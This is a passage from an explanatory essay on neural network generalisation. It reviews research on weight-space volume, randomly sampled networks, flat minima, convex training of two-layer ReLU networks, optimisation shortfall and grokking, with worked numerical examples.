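It also makes the volumes very hard to measure. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and one direction in a million has twice the usual radius. Each of those rare directions contributes 2^1,000, or about 10^301, times as much to the average as an ordinary one, so nearly all the volume lies in directions that a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that this kind of estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. They sample the flatter directions more often and correct for doing so, which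 raises the estimate. They also define the boundary by how much the network's predictions change instead of by its loss. They still find smaller regions around overfitted networks than around networks that generalise. This supports the direction of the earlier finding, but the figure of 10,000 orders of magnitude is unreliable.

Volume can explain generalisation only if training ends in different regions roughly in proportion to their size. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version of this claim, in which training samples solutions exactly according to their share of the space and their loss, is probably false for real networks. They defend a looser version, in which the share of runs that end in a region matches its size, but where those runs end within the region may not follow volume. In their account, random starting weights give each region a chance proportional to its size. The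 random-label experiments did not start from random weights, and plain SGD ended at solutions that it avoids from an ordinary start.

### Drawing networks at random

One way to isolate the effect of volume is to find networks that fit the training data without using an optimiser. A procedure called "Guess and Check" sets all the weights at random, tests whether the network gets every training example right, and draws new weights until it finds a network that does. No step in it favours simple solutions, small weights or flat regions, so if its networks generalise, it must be because most of the weight settings that fit the training data generalise too.

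Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that this happens when a small network could have produced the labels. Let q be the probability that a random draw computes the true rule exactly. The procedure needs about 1/q draws at most, on average, so in effect it chooses from a list of about 1/q candidates that does not depend on the training data. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε of new inputs gets all *n* training examples right with a probability of (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). The chance that any such candidate on the list survives is therefore at most about e^(−ε*n*)/q, which is small once *n* is well above log(1/q)/ε. Their exact condition is

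*n* > [ log(1/q) + 3 log(2/δ) ] / ε

and it guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee is useful only if q is not too small, and redundancy in the network keeps it large enough. Suppose each weight can take one of Q values, including zero. For a large network to copy a small one, some of its neurons must have the right incoming weights, and their weights from the surplus neurons must all be zero. The weights that feed the surplus neurons can take any values, because those neurons don't affect the copy. If the copy constrains *k* weights, q is at least Q^(−*k*).

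For example, a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has 1,013,001 weights, each with 16 possible values. If a network with hidden layers of five neurons could produce the labels, copying it into the large network would constrain 6,061 of those weights. The condition then requires about 168,000 examples for an error below 10% with 95% probability. The large network would still be over-parameterised, with about six weights per example. Applying the same reasoning to all possible weight settings, ignoring redundancy, would require 28 million examples.

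Real labels may not follow any small network exactly. Weights also vary continuously, so exact copies of a small network occupy zero volume in weight space. Madhow and Wang (2026) address both problems. They give the surplus neurons strongly negative offsets, so that these neurons output zero, and let the copied weights vary slightly around the right values. This produces a region of nonzero volume in which every network behaves almost like the small one. For wrong labels, they show that a modest amount of extra width is enough to store the corrections separately.

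But their guarantee weakens quickly with noise. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of the order of W × η, where W is the width of the large network. At a width of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds 100% when more than 1% of the labels are wrong. Networks may well do better than the bound, but this theorem does not prove it.

The experimental evidence for draw-and-check comes from Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of handwritten digits or of CIFAR-10 images, with between 2 and 32 training images. At these sizes, they found that random fits matched SGD on test accuracy. The training sets have to be tiny because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Random guessing would fit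 32 two-way labels about once in four billion tries. For a trained language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing a near-equivalent network at about one in 10^360,000,000.

That match depends on how they compared the networks. Once a network of this type classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its last layer of weights by ten changes none of its answers but makes it more confident in them. The loss on an image might fall from 0.31 to 0.00005 as a result. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled all the networks to a common weight size before calculating the loss, then compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. They acknowledge in the slides for their talk that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most random draws have a high rescaled loss. They also report that among networks with 100% training accuracy,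 those with a lower rescaled loss did better on new images, so matching on that loss removes part of what SGD contributes.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. A network with such large weights is very confident from the beginning, so its loss is close to zero as soon as its answers are right, and SGD has almost nothing left to follow. Training in effect stops with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the training images. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks in each way on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

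| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draw-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard starting scale | 96.3% |

The starting scale doesn't affect draw-and-check, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the network's answers. For SGD, the starting scale accounted for most of the difference in performance on new data. All these networks had perfect training accuracy, and those that started at a poor scale also had a low raw loss, so neither of the usual measures would have revealed the problem.

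The two explanations for generalisation can both be partly right. Randomly drawn networks that fitted the training data scored 82.8%, where guessing gives 50%, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the generalisation. Properly initialised SGD then cut the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. When Peleg and Hein used SGD to further train networks found by draw-and-check, almost all improved, although each already fitted the data. This is direct evidence that SGD moves towards better solutions within the set of exact fits, at least on very small training sets.

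Varying the width is another way to separate the two effects. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, while randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalised about equally well at every width and were no harder to find as width increased. They also trained their narrowest network on 400 images instead of a handful, and it still fitted them all and did much better on new images. A network that fits all 400 also fits any smaller set drawn from them, so the narrowest network could represent a much better solution to the small training set than the one SGD found from that set alone.

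*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) compares draw-and-check with gradient descent in matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that fills in the missing entries of a table of numbers by writing the table as a product of several matrices. The number of matrices corresponds to depth and their inner size to width. The paper proves that draw-and-check generalises worse as the width grows and better as the depth grows, and that gradient descent generalises better than draw-and-check when the network is wide.

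Each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum with as many terms as the width. When the width is very large, the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, so matching the known entries gives no information about the missing ones. In a product of many random matrices, however, every row is nearly a multiple of every other. If the first row of such a table is 1 and 2, and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be close to 6. A random product that matches the known entries then generalises to the missing ones, provided that the true table has this structure too.

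In the image experiments, by contrast, random fits generalised about as well when the networks were wider and worse when they were deeper. Peleg and Hein caution that this may hold only for very small training sets, and that deeper networks often do better when data are plentiful. Whether most exact fits are good evidently depends on the combination of architecture and task, so volume alone cannot be a complete explanation.

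### Flat and sharp solutions

A solution is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little in any direction, and sharp if the loss rises steeply in some directions. Flatness is closely related to volume, since a flat solution usually sits in a large basin, but it is a property of one solution and doesn't measure how many others there are.

Huang and colleagues give a reason why flat solutions might generalise. Changing a network's weights shifts the boundaries it draws between classes. If every training point lies well away from a boundary, small shifts do not change how the network classifies them. But in the bad solution to their toy problem, many training points lay in small regions of the right class surrounded by the wrong one, and slight changes to the weights made the network misclassify them. A new point close to one of these training points could be misclassified too.

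If flatness helps, we could train for it directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the training loss with the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so the method approximates it. Suppose a model with two weights, u and v, predicts u × v. The right answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If u = 2 and v = 0.6, the prediction is 1.2. Let ρ be 0.1.

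1. Calculate the slope of the loss at the current weights, which is (0.12, 0.40).
2. Move a distance of 0.1 in that direction, which is uphill. This gives trial weights of about (2.03, 0.70) and a worse prediction of 1.41.
3. Calculate the slope at the trial weights, which is about (0.29, 0.83).
4. Return to the original weights and take a normal downhill step using the slope from the trial weights. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are about (1.97, 0.52).

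Ordinary gradient descent would have used the slope from the first stage and moved to (1.99, 0.56). The difference matters most near an exact fit, where the ordinary slope vanishes and gradient descent stops. The slope at the trial point does not vanish there, so the weights keep drifting along the set of exact fits towards flatter ones, in this model towards (1, 1). Each step needs two slope calculations instead of one, and Scherlis and Belrose describe the method as improving generalisation but slowing training. The improvement comes from changing the training objective, so a solution that is better on the new objective may well have a higher ordinary training loss.

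The simplest definition of flatness can give different values for weights that compute the same function. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are the same function, but moving each pair by a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss to about 0.011 for the first and about 0.50 for the second, so the second is nearly fifty times as sharp. Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017, and Huang and colleagues accept it. In this model, the drift of sharpness-aware minimisation towards (1, 1) would not improve performance on new data, because the function stays the same.

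One way to fix this is to measure flatness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 10% changes the prediction to 1.21 for either pair, so the two solutions count as equally flat. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region also avoids the problem in this example. Multiplying u by ten and dividing v by ten stretches the region in one direction and shrinks it equally in the other, so its area stays the same. These effects no longer cancel exactly when a neuron has different numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, and Huang and colleagues list the right definition of volume among their open questions.

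Flatness measures that are immune to rescaling have not settled whether flatness predicts generalisation. Scherlis and Belrose regard the link as fairly robust despite known counterexamples. Peleg and Hein call its relevance unclear, citing a 2023 study by Andriushchenko, Hein and others that tested such measures. The networks ranged from image classifiers trained from scratch to large pretrained models adapted to new tasks. Sharpness correlated poorly with test error and more with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes help generalisation and sometimes harm it. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. This is stronger evidence than comparisons between an ordinary network and a deliberately spoiled one, because the study compared networks that someone might realistically choose between.

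In another small problem, a solution can be as flat as possible and still be useless. Each input is a list of three numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and an offset, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Sharpness is the sum of the loss's curvature along every weight. When the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness of an exact fit is the sum of the squared slopes of the prediction with respect to each weight, averaged over the training examples. In the two-weight model, this is the sum of the squared weights.

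If a neuron outputs *h* and its outgoing weight is *a*, it adds *h*² to that sum for the outgoing weight and *a*² for each of the three incoming weights and the offset, giving *h*² + 4*a*² in total. This is at least 4 × |*ah*|, because (*h* − 2|*a*|)² can't be negative. The neurons' contributions *ah* must add up to +1 or −1, so no exact fit can have a sharpness below 4.

A network can fit the training set exactly by giving each example its own neuron, with incoming weights and an offset that make it respond only to that example. If the neuron outputs √2 and its outgoing weight is 1/√2 for a label of +1 or −1/√2 for a label of −1, the sum for its example is 2 + 4 × ½ = 4. This network is a lookup table, and no exact fit is flatter. On any input outside the training set, all its neurons output 0, so the network outputs 0 when the correct answer is +1 or −1.

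Removing the offsets reverses the result. A neuron without an offset responds to either an input or its mirror image, unless its total is zero, so it can't single out one example from all the rest. Every flattest exact fit then provably generalises for inputs of this kind, whatever their length, given enough examples. Whether flatness helps can therefore depend on an architectural detail that most people would overlook.

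Even when flatness guarantees generalisation, the guarantee can be weak. Liang, Wang and colleagues prove in a 2025 paper, cited by Madhow and Wang, that flat solutions of networks with one hidden layer generalise, but that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The guarantee for solutions with small weights does not have this exponential growth.

A preference for flat solutions can also lead training away from the right answer. Huang and colleagues arranged red and blue points in rings so that a circle separated the classes. When the gap between the two innermost rings was wide, networks consistently learned the circle. When the gap was narrow, the circle was still correct, but it passed very close to all the points on both rings, which made it a sharp solution. SGD instead found irregular boundaries that picked out the red points individually and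 stayed away from the more numerous blue ones.

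## What happens when a small network is trained to its exact optimum

For most neural networks, researchers can't calculate the best attainable value of the training objective, so they can't tell how far short of it a training run has stopped. Networks with a single hidden layer and weight decay are an exception. Researchers can solve small cases exactly, then measure the shortfall and check whether removing it improves performance on new data.

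### From a network to a convex problem

An objective is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex objective has no false minima, which are points lower than everything nearby but higher than the true minimum elsewhere, so a downhill method with suitable steps reaches the best value from any start. A neural network's training objective is generally not convex, but Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a convex problem with the same minimum for one class of networks.

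These networks have *m* hidden neurons, where *m* is the width. Each is a ReLU, which outputs zero unless its weighted total is positive. The prediction for an input x is

a₁ × max(0, u₁·x) + … + a_m × max(0, u_m·x)

where u₁ is the list of weights coming into the first neuron and a₁ is its outgoing weight. An extra input that always equals 1 gives each neuron an offset. The training objective is

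½ × (sum of squared errors) + (β/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where β sets the strength of the weight decay.

The conversion starts with the penalty on a single neuron, which is smallest, among the scalings of u and a that give the same output, when ‖u‖ and |a| are equal. The penalty is then β × |a| × ‖u‖, or β times the norm of the vector |a|u. Because this norm is not squared, the penalty favours solutions with few active neurons, much as penalising the absolute values of the weights in a linear model favours using few features.

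The next step is to list the on/off patterns that a neuron can show on the training data. A neuron is on for an input if its weighted sum is positive. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) gives the example of three inputs, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). Three inputs could have eight patterns, but the first two point in the same direction, so every neuron is on for both or off for both. That leaves four patterns, one of which is off for all three inputs and can be ignored.

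Once the pattern is fixed, a neuron is just a linear model on the examples for which it is on. The convex problem therefore gives each pattern i two linear models, v_i for neurons with a positive outgoing weight and w_i for those with a negative one. The prediction for a training example x is the sum of (v_i − w_i)·x over all the patterns in which that example is on. The problem is to minimise

½ × (sum of squared errors) + β × (‖v₁‖ + ‖w₁‖ + … + ‖v_P‖ + ‖w_P‖)

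where P is the number of patterns. Each linear model must also match its own pattern: v_i·x and w_i·x can't be negative for an example that is on, or positive for one that is off. The predictions are now linear in the unknowns, so the whole problem is convex.

Suppose there are two training examples with inputs 1 and −1, both labelled 1, and β is 0.1. A neuron without an offset can be on for either example but not both. The convex problem therefore splits into two identical halves, and the best linear model in each predicts 0.9 instead of 1. Each half contributes 0.005 from the error and 0.09 from the penalty, so the minimum is 0.19.

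Pilanci and Ergen's equivalence theorem states that the network and the convex problem have the same minimum if the network's width is at least *m*\*, the number of non-zero linear models in the convex solution. This number never needs to exceed the number of training examples plus one. In the example, *m*\* is 2. A network with one neuron can fit only one of the two training examples, so its minimum is 0.095 + 0.5 = 0.595.

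Their proof uses duality theory, but there is a shorter argument. For any network, we can group the neurons by their pattern and the sign of a, then add the vectors |a|u within each group. Each sum still matches its pattern, and its norm is no larger than the sum of the separate norms, so the convex objective is no higher than the network's. To go the other way, we turn each non-zero v into a neuron with incoming weights v/√‖v‖ and an outgoing weight of √‖v‖. We do the same for each non-zero w, but make the outgoing weight negative. Each neuron's penalty is exactly β times the norm of its v or w, so the network matches the convex objective if it is wide enough to include all the neurons.

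### How ordinary training gets stuck

Suppose a network with two neurons is trained on the two-example problem, starting from small positive weights. Both neurons are on for the input 1 and off for −1, so the second example doesn't affect the gradient of the objective. Gradient descent with very small steps improves the fit to the first example and stops at an objective value of 0.595, although two neurons can reach 0.19.

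Ergen and Pilanci prove that every stationary point, roughly a point where the objective has no downhill slope, is a global optimum of a smaller convex problem that includes only *m* of the patterns. On this view, a stuck network's objective is already as low as its current patterns allow, and only different patterns can lower it further. SGD usually gets only near a stationary point, so the theorem describes actual training runs approximately.

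The theorem also suggests that width helps because a wider network is more likely to start with the patterns it needs. If the outgoing weights in the example start positive and each incoming weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that all *m* neurons start on the same side is 2^(1−*m*), which is 50% for two neurons and 0.2% for ten.

Both papers show this in an experiment with five training examples. The inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the labels are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and β is 0.001. SGD ran ten times each at widths 8, 15 and 50. At width 8 it tended to get stuck above the optimum that the convex solver found, but more runs reached the optimum as the width grew.

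Even the narrowest of these networks, with eight neurons, was over-parameterised. With an offset, each neuron has three weights, so the network had 24 weights for five examples. It could also represent the optimum, which needs at most six neurons. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find the optimum, even when a network has more weights than examples and enough neurons to represent it.

Reaching the optimum does not always improve predictions. In the two-example problem, suppose the true function is |x| and new inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The optimum then has an expected squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.505 for the stuck solution. But if the true function is zero for negative inputs, so that the second label is a mistake, the optimum has an error of 0.41 and the stuck solution 0.005. The stuck solution does better in this case because it happens not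 to fit the mistaken label, even though doing so would lower the training loss.

### What an exact answer costs

The convex problem is easy to solve only if the list of patterns is short. Its length depends on the rank *r* of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For *n* examples,

P ≤ 2 × [ C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *r*−1) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 1,000 examples, this allows 2,000 patterns at rank 2, about a million at rank 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ at rank 10. If each input has *d* numbers, a standard solver takes time of the order of at most

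*d*³ × *r*³ × (*n*/*r*)^(3*r*)

For a fixed rank, this bound is polynomial in the number of examples, which Pilanci and Ergen describe as an exponential improvement on earlier exact methods. They point out that convolutional networks apply small filters to images, often three pixels by three, which keeps the rank at nine or below. But a polynomial running time can still be impractical. At rank nine, doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by 2²⁷, or about 134 million. When the rank equals the number of inputs, the running time grows exponentially with that number. No method can avoid this, even for two neurons, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

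Ergen and Pilanci offer an approximation that finds the patterns from a low-rank version of the data. For a typical case, they guarantee an objective within a factor of (1 + σ/β)² of the optimum, where σ is the largest singular value that the low-rank version leaves out and β is the strength of the weight decay. They expect this factor to be close to 1 because singular values often fall quickly. But with σ = 1 and β = 0.001 it is about a million, so the guarantee is of little use when the weight decay is weak.

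The usual shortcut is to draw random weight lists and keep only the patterns they produce. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) proves that the reduced problem still has the network's true minimum if the sample includes every pattern that an optimal network uses and the network is wide enough for the solution. Nobody knows those patterns in advance, so the exact optimum that a convex solver finds for its sample may be far from the optimum for the network.

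### Does the lower objective bring better predictions?

Ergen and Pilanci trained a 50-neuron network to predict each value in heartbeat recordings from the previous three. With β at 0.005, SGD ended with a higher objective than the convex method at every learning rate they tried. Its predictions on test data were also poor, and worse than the convex method's. But the network had only 200 weights (without offsets) for more than 1,500 training examples, so it was far from over-parameterised.

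A comparison of the two methods used 90 datasets from the public UCI repository, each with fewer than 5,000 examples, with β set to 0.001. As the networks became wider, the gap in test performance closed, and the two methods' scores on each dataset became nearly equal. This fits the idea that wide networks start with most of the patterns they need. It also suggests that exact optimisation helps least in the most over-parameterised networks, though the evidence is indirect because solutions with different objective values can have similar test scores.

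Mishkin and colleagues also found that SGD sometimes got stuck at a moderate width. They generated labels with a random network of 100 neurons and tried to recover them with ten runs of SGD. Four runs ended at poor stationary points, while every run of the convex solver classified the whole training set correctly. The convex solver had an advantage because its patterns included every one SGD had passed through, plus 100 random ones.

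In a larger comparison, they made 438 training problems from 73 UCI datasets and six penalty strengths. They counted a problem as solved if the final objective was at most twice the lowest value any method found, a loose criterion that only large failures would miss. Their convex solver solved 25% more problems than the best of the ordinary methods, even though SGD and Adam each had the best of seven step sizes and three random starts.

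Their test accuracies differ much less. On 20 UCI datasets, with the penalty strength chosen by cross-validation for each method, the convex solver had a higher median accuracy than Adam on seven, a lower one on nine and the same on four. Against SGD, it was ahead on ten, behind on eight and level on two. The biggest difference was on a dataset of fetal heart recordings, where Adam failed, scoring 36.5% against the convex solver's 89.9%. On a dataset of car ratings, Adam was ahead by 94.8% to 87.8%. Because each method had its own penalty strength, the methods were often minimising different objectives. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to which method to use, but it can't show whether a lower value of a given objective improves generalisation.

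An experiment by Pilanci and Ergen addresses that question more directly. They trained a network with 12 neurons on 106 examples from two classes of CIFAR-10 images, each reduced to 100 numbers. The network has 1,212 weights for 106 examples, so it is clearly over-parameterised. They compared gradient descent with three convex solutions that used different samples of patterns.

| Method | Training objective | Test accuracy |
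|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0042 | 62.75% |
| Convex, patterns of the untrained network | 0.0032 | 60.15% |
| Convex, the same patterns plus altered copies | 0.0032 | 60.20% |
| Convex, patterns of the trained network plus random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% |

Optimisation shortfall could explain the last row, which has the lowest objective and the highest test accuracy, but not the two middle rows, which have both a lower objective and a lower test accuracy than gradient descent. Their patterns came from random starting weights, whereas gradient descent could change its patterns during training. Gradient descent apparently found patterns that suited new images better, though it used them less well to lower the training objective. The best result combined these learned patterns with extra random ones and an exact solution. The extra patterns may have given it more than 12 neurons, so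 some of its advantage could come from width.

Ergen and Pilanci also report better results for the convex method on full image datasets. With β at 0.001 and 4,096 neurons, it raised the best test accuracy from 54.16% to 56.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.02% to 90.57% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. On CIFAR-100, with 512 neurons, it raised the best accuracy from 19.95% to 26.84%. These networks have many more weights than examples, so the results seem to contradict the idea that the shortfall matters least in such networks.

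But they are weak evidence of a shortfall, because neither side of the comparison is an exact optimum. The convex method used only a sample of the patterns, and Ergen and Pilanci minimised its objective with ordinary optimisers such as SGD and Adam. They also replaced the requirement that each linear model match its pattern with a mild penalty for breaking it. For CIFAR-10, the convex problem has separate linear models for each of the ten classes, giving it about 250 million parameters, compared with 12.6 million in the network. Random patterns did much worse than patterns from random convolutional filters, which build in some knowledge of how images are structured. Any of these differences could account for a gain of a few percentage points.

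Dropping the requirement altogether gives a relaxed problem that is much faster to solve. Mishkin and colleagues show that it is equivalent to training a "gated" network, in which the on/off patterns are fixed and don't depend on the weights. But the relaxed problem's minimum can be lower than any ReLU network could reach. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the labels are 1 and −1, and β is 0.1. The relaxed problem can fit both examples using one linear model with weights of about (0.93, −0.93), in the pattern that is on for both examples, for an objective of 0.136. A ReLU neuron with those weights would be off for the second example. A ReLU network needs one neuron for each label, and its minimum is 0.19.

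Mishkin and colleagues bound the difference between the two minima by a quantity proportional to the weight decay β, so the difference disappears as β goes to zero. The bound is also proportional to a measure of how unevenly the data vary in different directions, and this measure can be large. Anyone who uses the relaxed minimum as a benchmark may therefore find a shortfall that no optimiser could remove.

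The relaxed problem is exact for gated networks themselves, and it gives a fairer comparison on images. Better optimisation made little difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the convex solver reached 97.6% test accuracy and the best ordinary optimiser reached 98.0%. It helped modestly on CIFAR-10, where the convex solver reached 56.4% and the best ordinary optimiser 54.3%.

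All these networks have a single hidden layer. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) extends the method to a group of parallel three-layer networks whose outputs are summed. The list then has to cover the patterns of both hidden layers, and the computation time stays polynomial only if the width of each network is fixed. The result also requires enough parallel networks, so it does not apply to a single ordinary three-layer network.

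### How often training misses a known optimum

The cleanest measurements of the shortfall come from problems with one input number and two classes. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which functions are optimal here, so they could calculate the true minimum without sampling patterns.

The network's output in such a problem is a line made of straight pieces. Drabik and colleagues require it to be at least 1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. If the offsets are not penalised, the smallest weight penalty for producing a given line equals the total change in its slope. For inputs of −2, −1, 1 and 2, labelled positive, negative, positive and negative, the best line has slopes of −2, 1 and −2. The slope changes by 3 at each of the two bends, so the penalty is 6. But a network with four neurons also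 has stationary points with penalties of 7 and 11, where training could stop.

Adding a skip connection removes these false stopping points. The connection adds a straight line, a₀x + b₀, directly from the input to the output, with no penalty on its two weights. Drabik and colleagues prove that the optimal functions stay the same, given a mild condition on the data. With the connection and sufficiently weak weight decay, every stationary point that classifies all the training examples correctly is a global optimum, whatever the width. The difference between training with and without the connection therefore comes from the shape of the objective, not from a change in the optimal functions.

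The experiment testing this used 6,000 runs of Adam, each lasting 20 million steps. The training sets had between 4 and 36 examples and the networks between 4 and 60 neurons, and there were always at least as many weights as examples. A separate convex solver computed the true minimum. With the skip connection, training consistently reached the optimum or came close to it. Without the connection, the best runs reached the optimum, but the average and the worst typically remained well above it.

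Too few training steps is an unlikely explanation for runs this long. Shortfalls were common in networks without the connection, even though every run in the comparison had perfect training accuracy. The comparison probably understates the problem, because it leaves out runs that misclassified any training example, which were common only at the smallest widths.

These results suggest that extra width does not always solve the problem. At the largest widths, the networks had between 5 and 15 times as many weights as examples, yet Drabik and colleagues describe a substantial average shortfall as typical of their experiments without the skip connection. On the UCI datasets, by contrast, the gap in test scores closed as networks grew. The two studies used different data and measured different things, and a network of 60 neurons is still small. Extra width makes a shortfall less likely in some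 settings, but in Drabik and colleagues' experiments the skip connection, which adds two weights, helped more.

Drabik and colleagues measured how often training falls short of the optimum, but not how much this harms performance on new data. Their theory shows that when the offsets carry no penalty, there are usually infinitely many optimal lines. Between two label switches, for example, the line can rise to a single sharp peak or replace the peak with two gentler bends, and the total change in slope is the same. These lines give different predictions on new inputs, and which one training finds depends on implicit bias. Penalising the offsets as well leaves exactly one optimal line, with a single bend in each stretch of same-label examples between two switches.

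## Grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises much later

Ordinary training sometimes reaches a better-optimised solution by itself, but only if it continues long after it seems to have finished. The network first fits its training examples perfectly while doing no better than guessing on new ones. Many thousands of steps later, its accuracy on new examples climbs quickly, often to 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this delayed generalisation its name.

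### The original experiment

Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Their best-known case is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 is 13, and division undoes multiplication on the same clock. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network had about 400,000 weights for 4,656 training examples, not counting the weights that represent the symbols.

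Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half of the division table stayed barely above chance for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to come close to perfect. The loss on that half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. When a network trained on 25–30% of the entries in a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

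Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. Grokking is easy to reproduce with weight decay. In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), all 15 runs with weight decay grokked addition modulo 113 when trained on 30% of the addition table, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. But the famous million-step run used no weight decay, which is a problem for the best-developed explanation of grokking.

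### How weight decay can favour the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the network contains two competing mechanisms, one that memorises the training examples and one that follows the rule behind them. The network learns the memorising mechanism first, but the rule-following one needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

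For modular addition, the rule is known from a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues took apart a trained transformer. The network turns the two numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. An answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 when k = 1, but it scores −0.61 when k = 40, so a few values of k together single out the right answer. This works equally well for pairs of numbers that were not in the training set.

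A logit is the network's score for a possible answer. Even after the network gets every training answer right, larger logits lower the training loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

Their simplest model has a rule-following mechanism of strength g and a memorising one of strength m, which give identical logits on the training data. Only the sum g + m then affects the training loss. The penalty is proportional to

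g^(2/κ) × P_g² + m^(2/κ) × P_m²

where P_g and P_m are the weight norms that the mechanisms need at a strength of 1, and doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^κ. If κ is at least 2, the lowest penalty comes from putting all the strength into the more efficient mechanism. If κ is below 2, both survive, each with a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In their simulation κ was 1.2 and memorising needed twice the norm, so at the optimum the rule is 2³ = 8 times as strong.

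The simulation showed grokking: the rule did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500. The delay disappeared when Varma and colleagues made the two mechanisms equally quick to learn, and the rule never took over when they made it less efficient than memorising.

On this account, the early solution is not fully optimised, because the general rule can reach the same training loss with a smaller penalty. In one of their transformer runs, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked, and stayed perfect afterwards. The training loss and the norm then both fell until step 1,500, so the objective was still improving, but the test loss began to fall only around step 3,500.

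### The critical amount of data

Memorising sometimes takes a smaller weight norm than following the rule. Suppose a network fits its training set with the smallest possible norm, and an example is then added. The smallest norm that fits the larger set can't be lower than before, because any weights that fit the larger set also fit the smaller one. If the network follows the rule, it already gets the new example right and its norm stays the same. If it memorises, it will usually get the new example wrong and need a larger norm to store it.

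A simplified calculation shows where the two costs cross. Suppose each memorised example needs its own weights, so that their squared sizes add up. If storing one example at a given confidence takes squared weights of m, and the rule takes R for any number of examples, then memorising D examples incurs a penalty of λ × mD and the rule a penalty of λ × R. The two are equal when

D = R/m

Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size. Their argument requires only that the weight norm needed to memorise keeps rising as the dataset grows, whether or not the rise is linear. The strength of weight decay, λ, cancels out because both mechanisms can fit the training data perfectly, so it should affect how quickly the mechanism with the smaller norm takes over but not which one does. In the two-solution example, λ mattered because the rule got some training examples slightly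 wrong.

Experiments on addition modulo 113 tested this argument about weight size. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the training set grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the cosine rule needed weights of about the same size however much data they had. The weight size needed varied considerably between random initialisations, though, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than those using the rule.

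A more surprising prediction is that grokking can reverse, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They trained networks on the whole table of 12,769 sums, then continued training on a small part of it. The rule the networks had learned still fit every remaining example, so only the weight penalty could favour a different solution. With few enough examples, test accuracy fell, in many cases almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The fall was sharp and occurred at almost the same training-set size for every strength of weight decay. This is strong evidence for the account because they predicted it in advance, and an explanation in which longer training improves the network would predict the opposite. It is also a case of objective mismatch, since below this critical size the better-optimised solution generalises worse.

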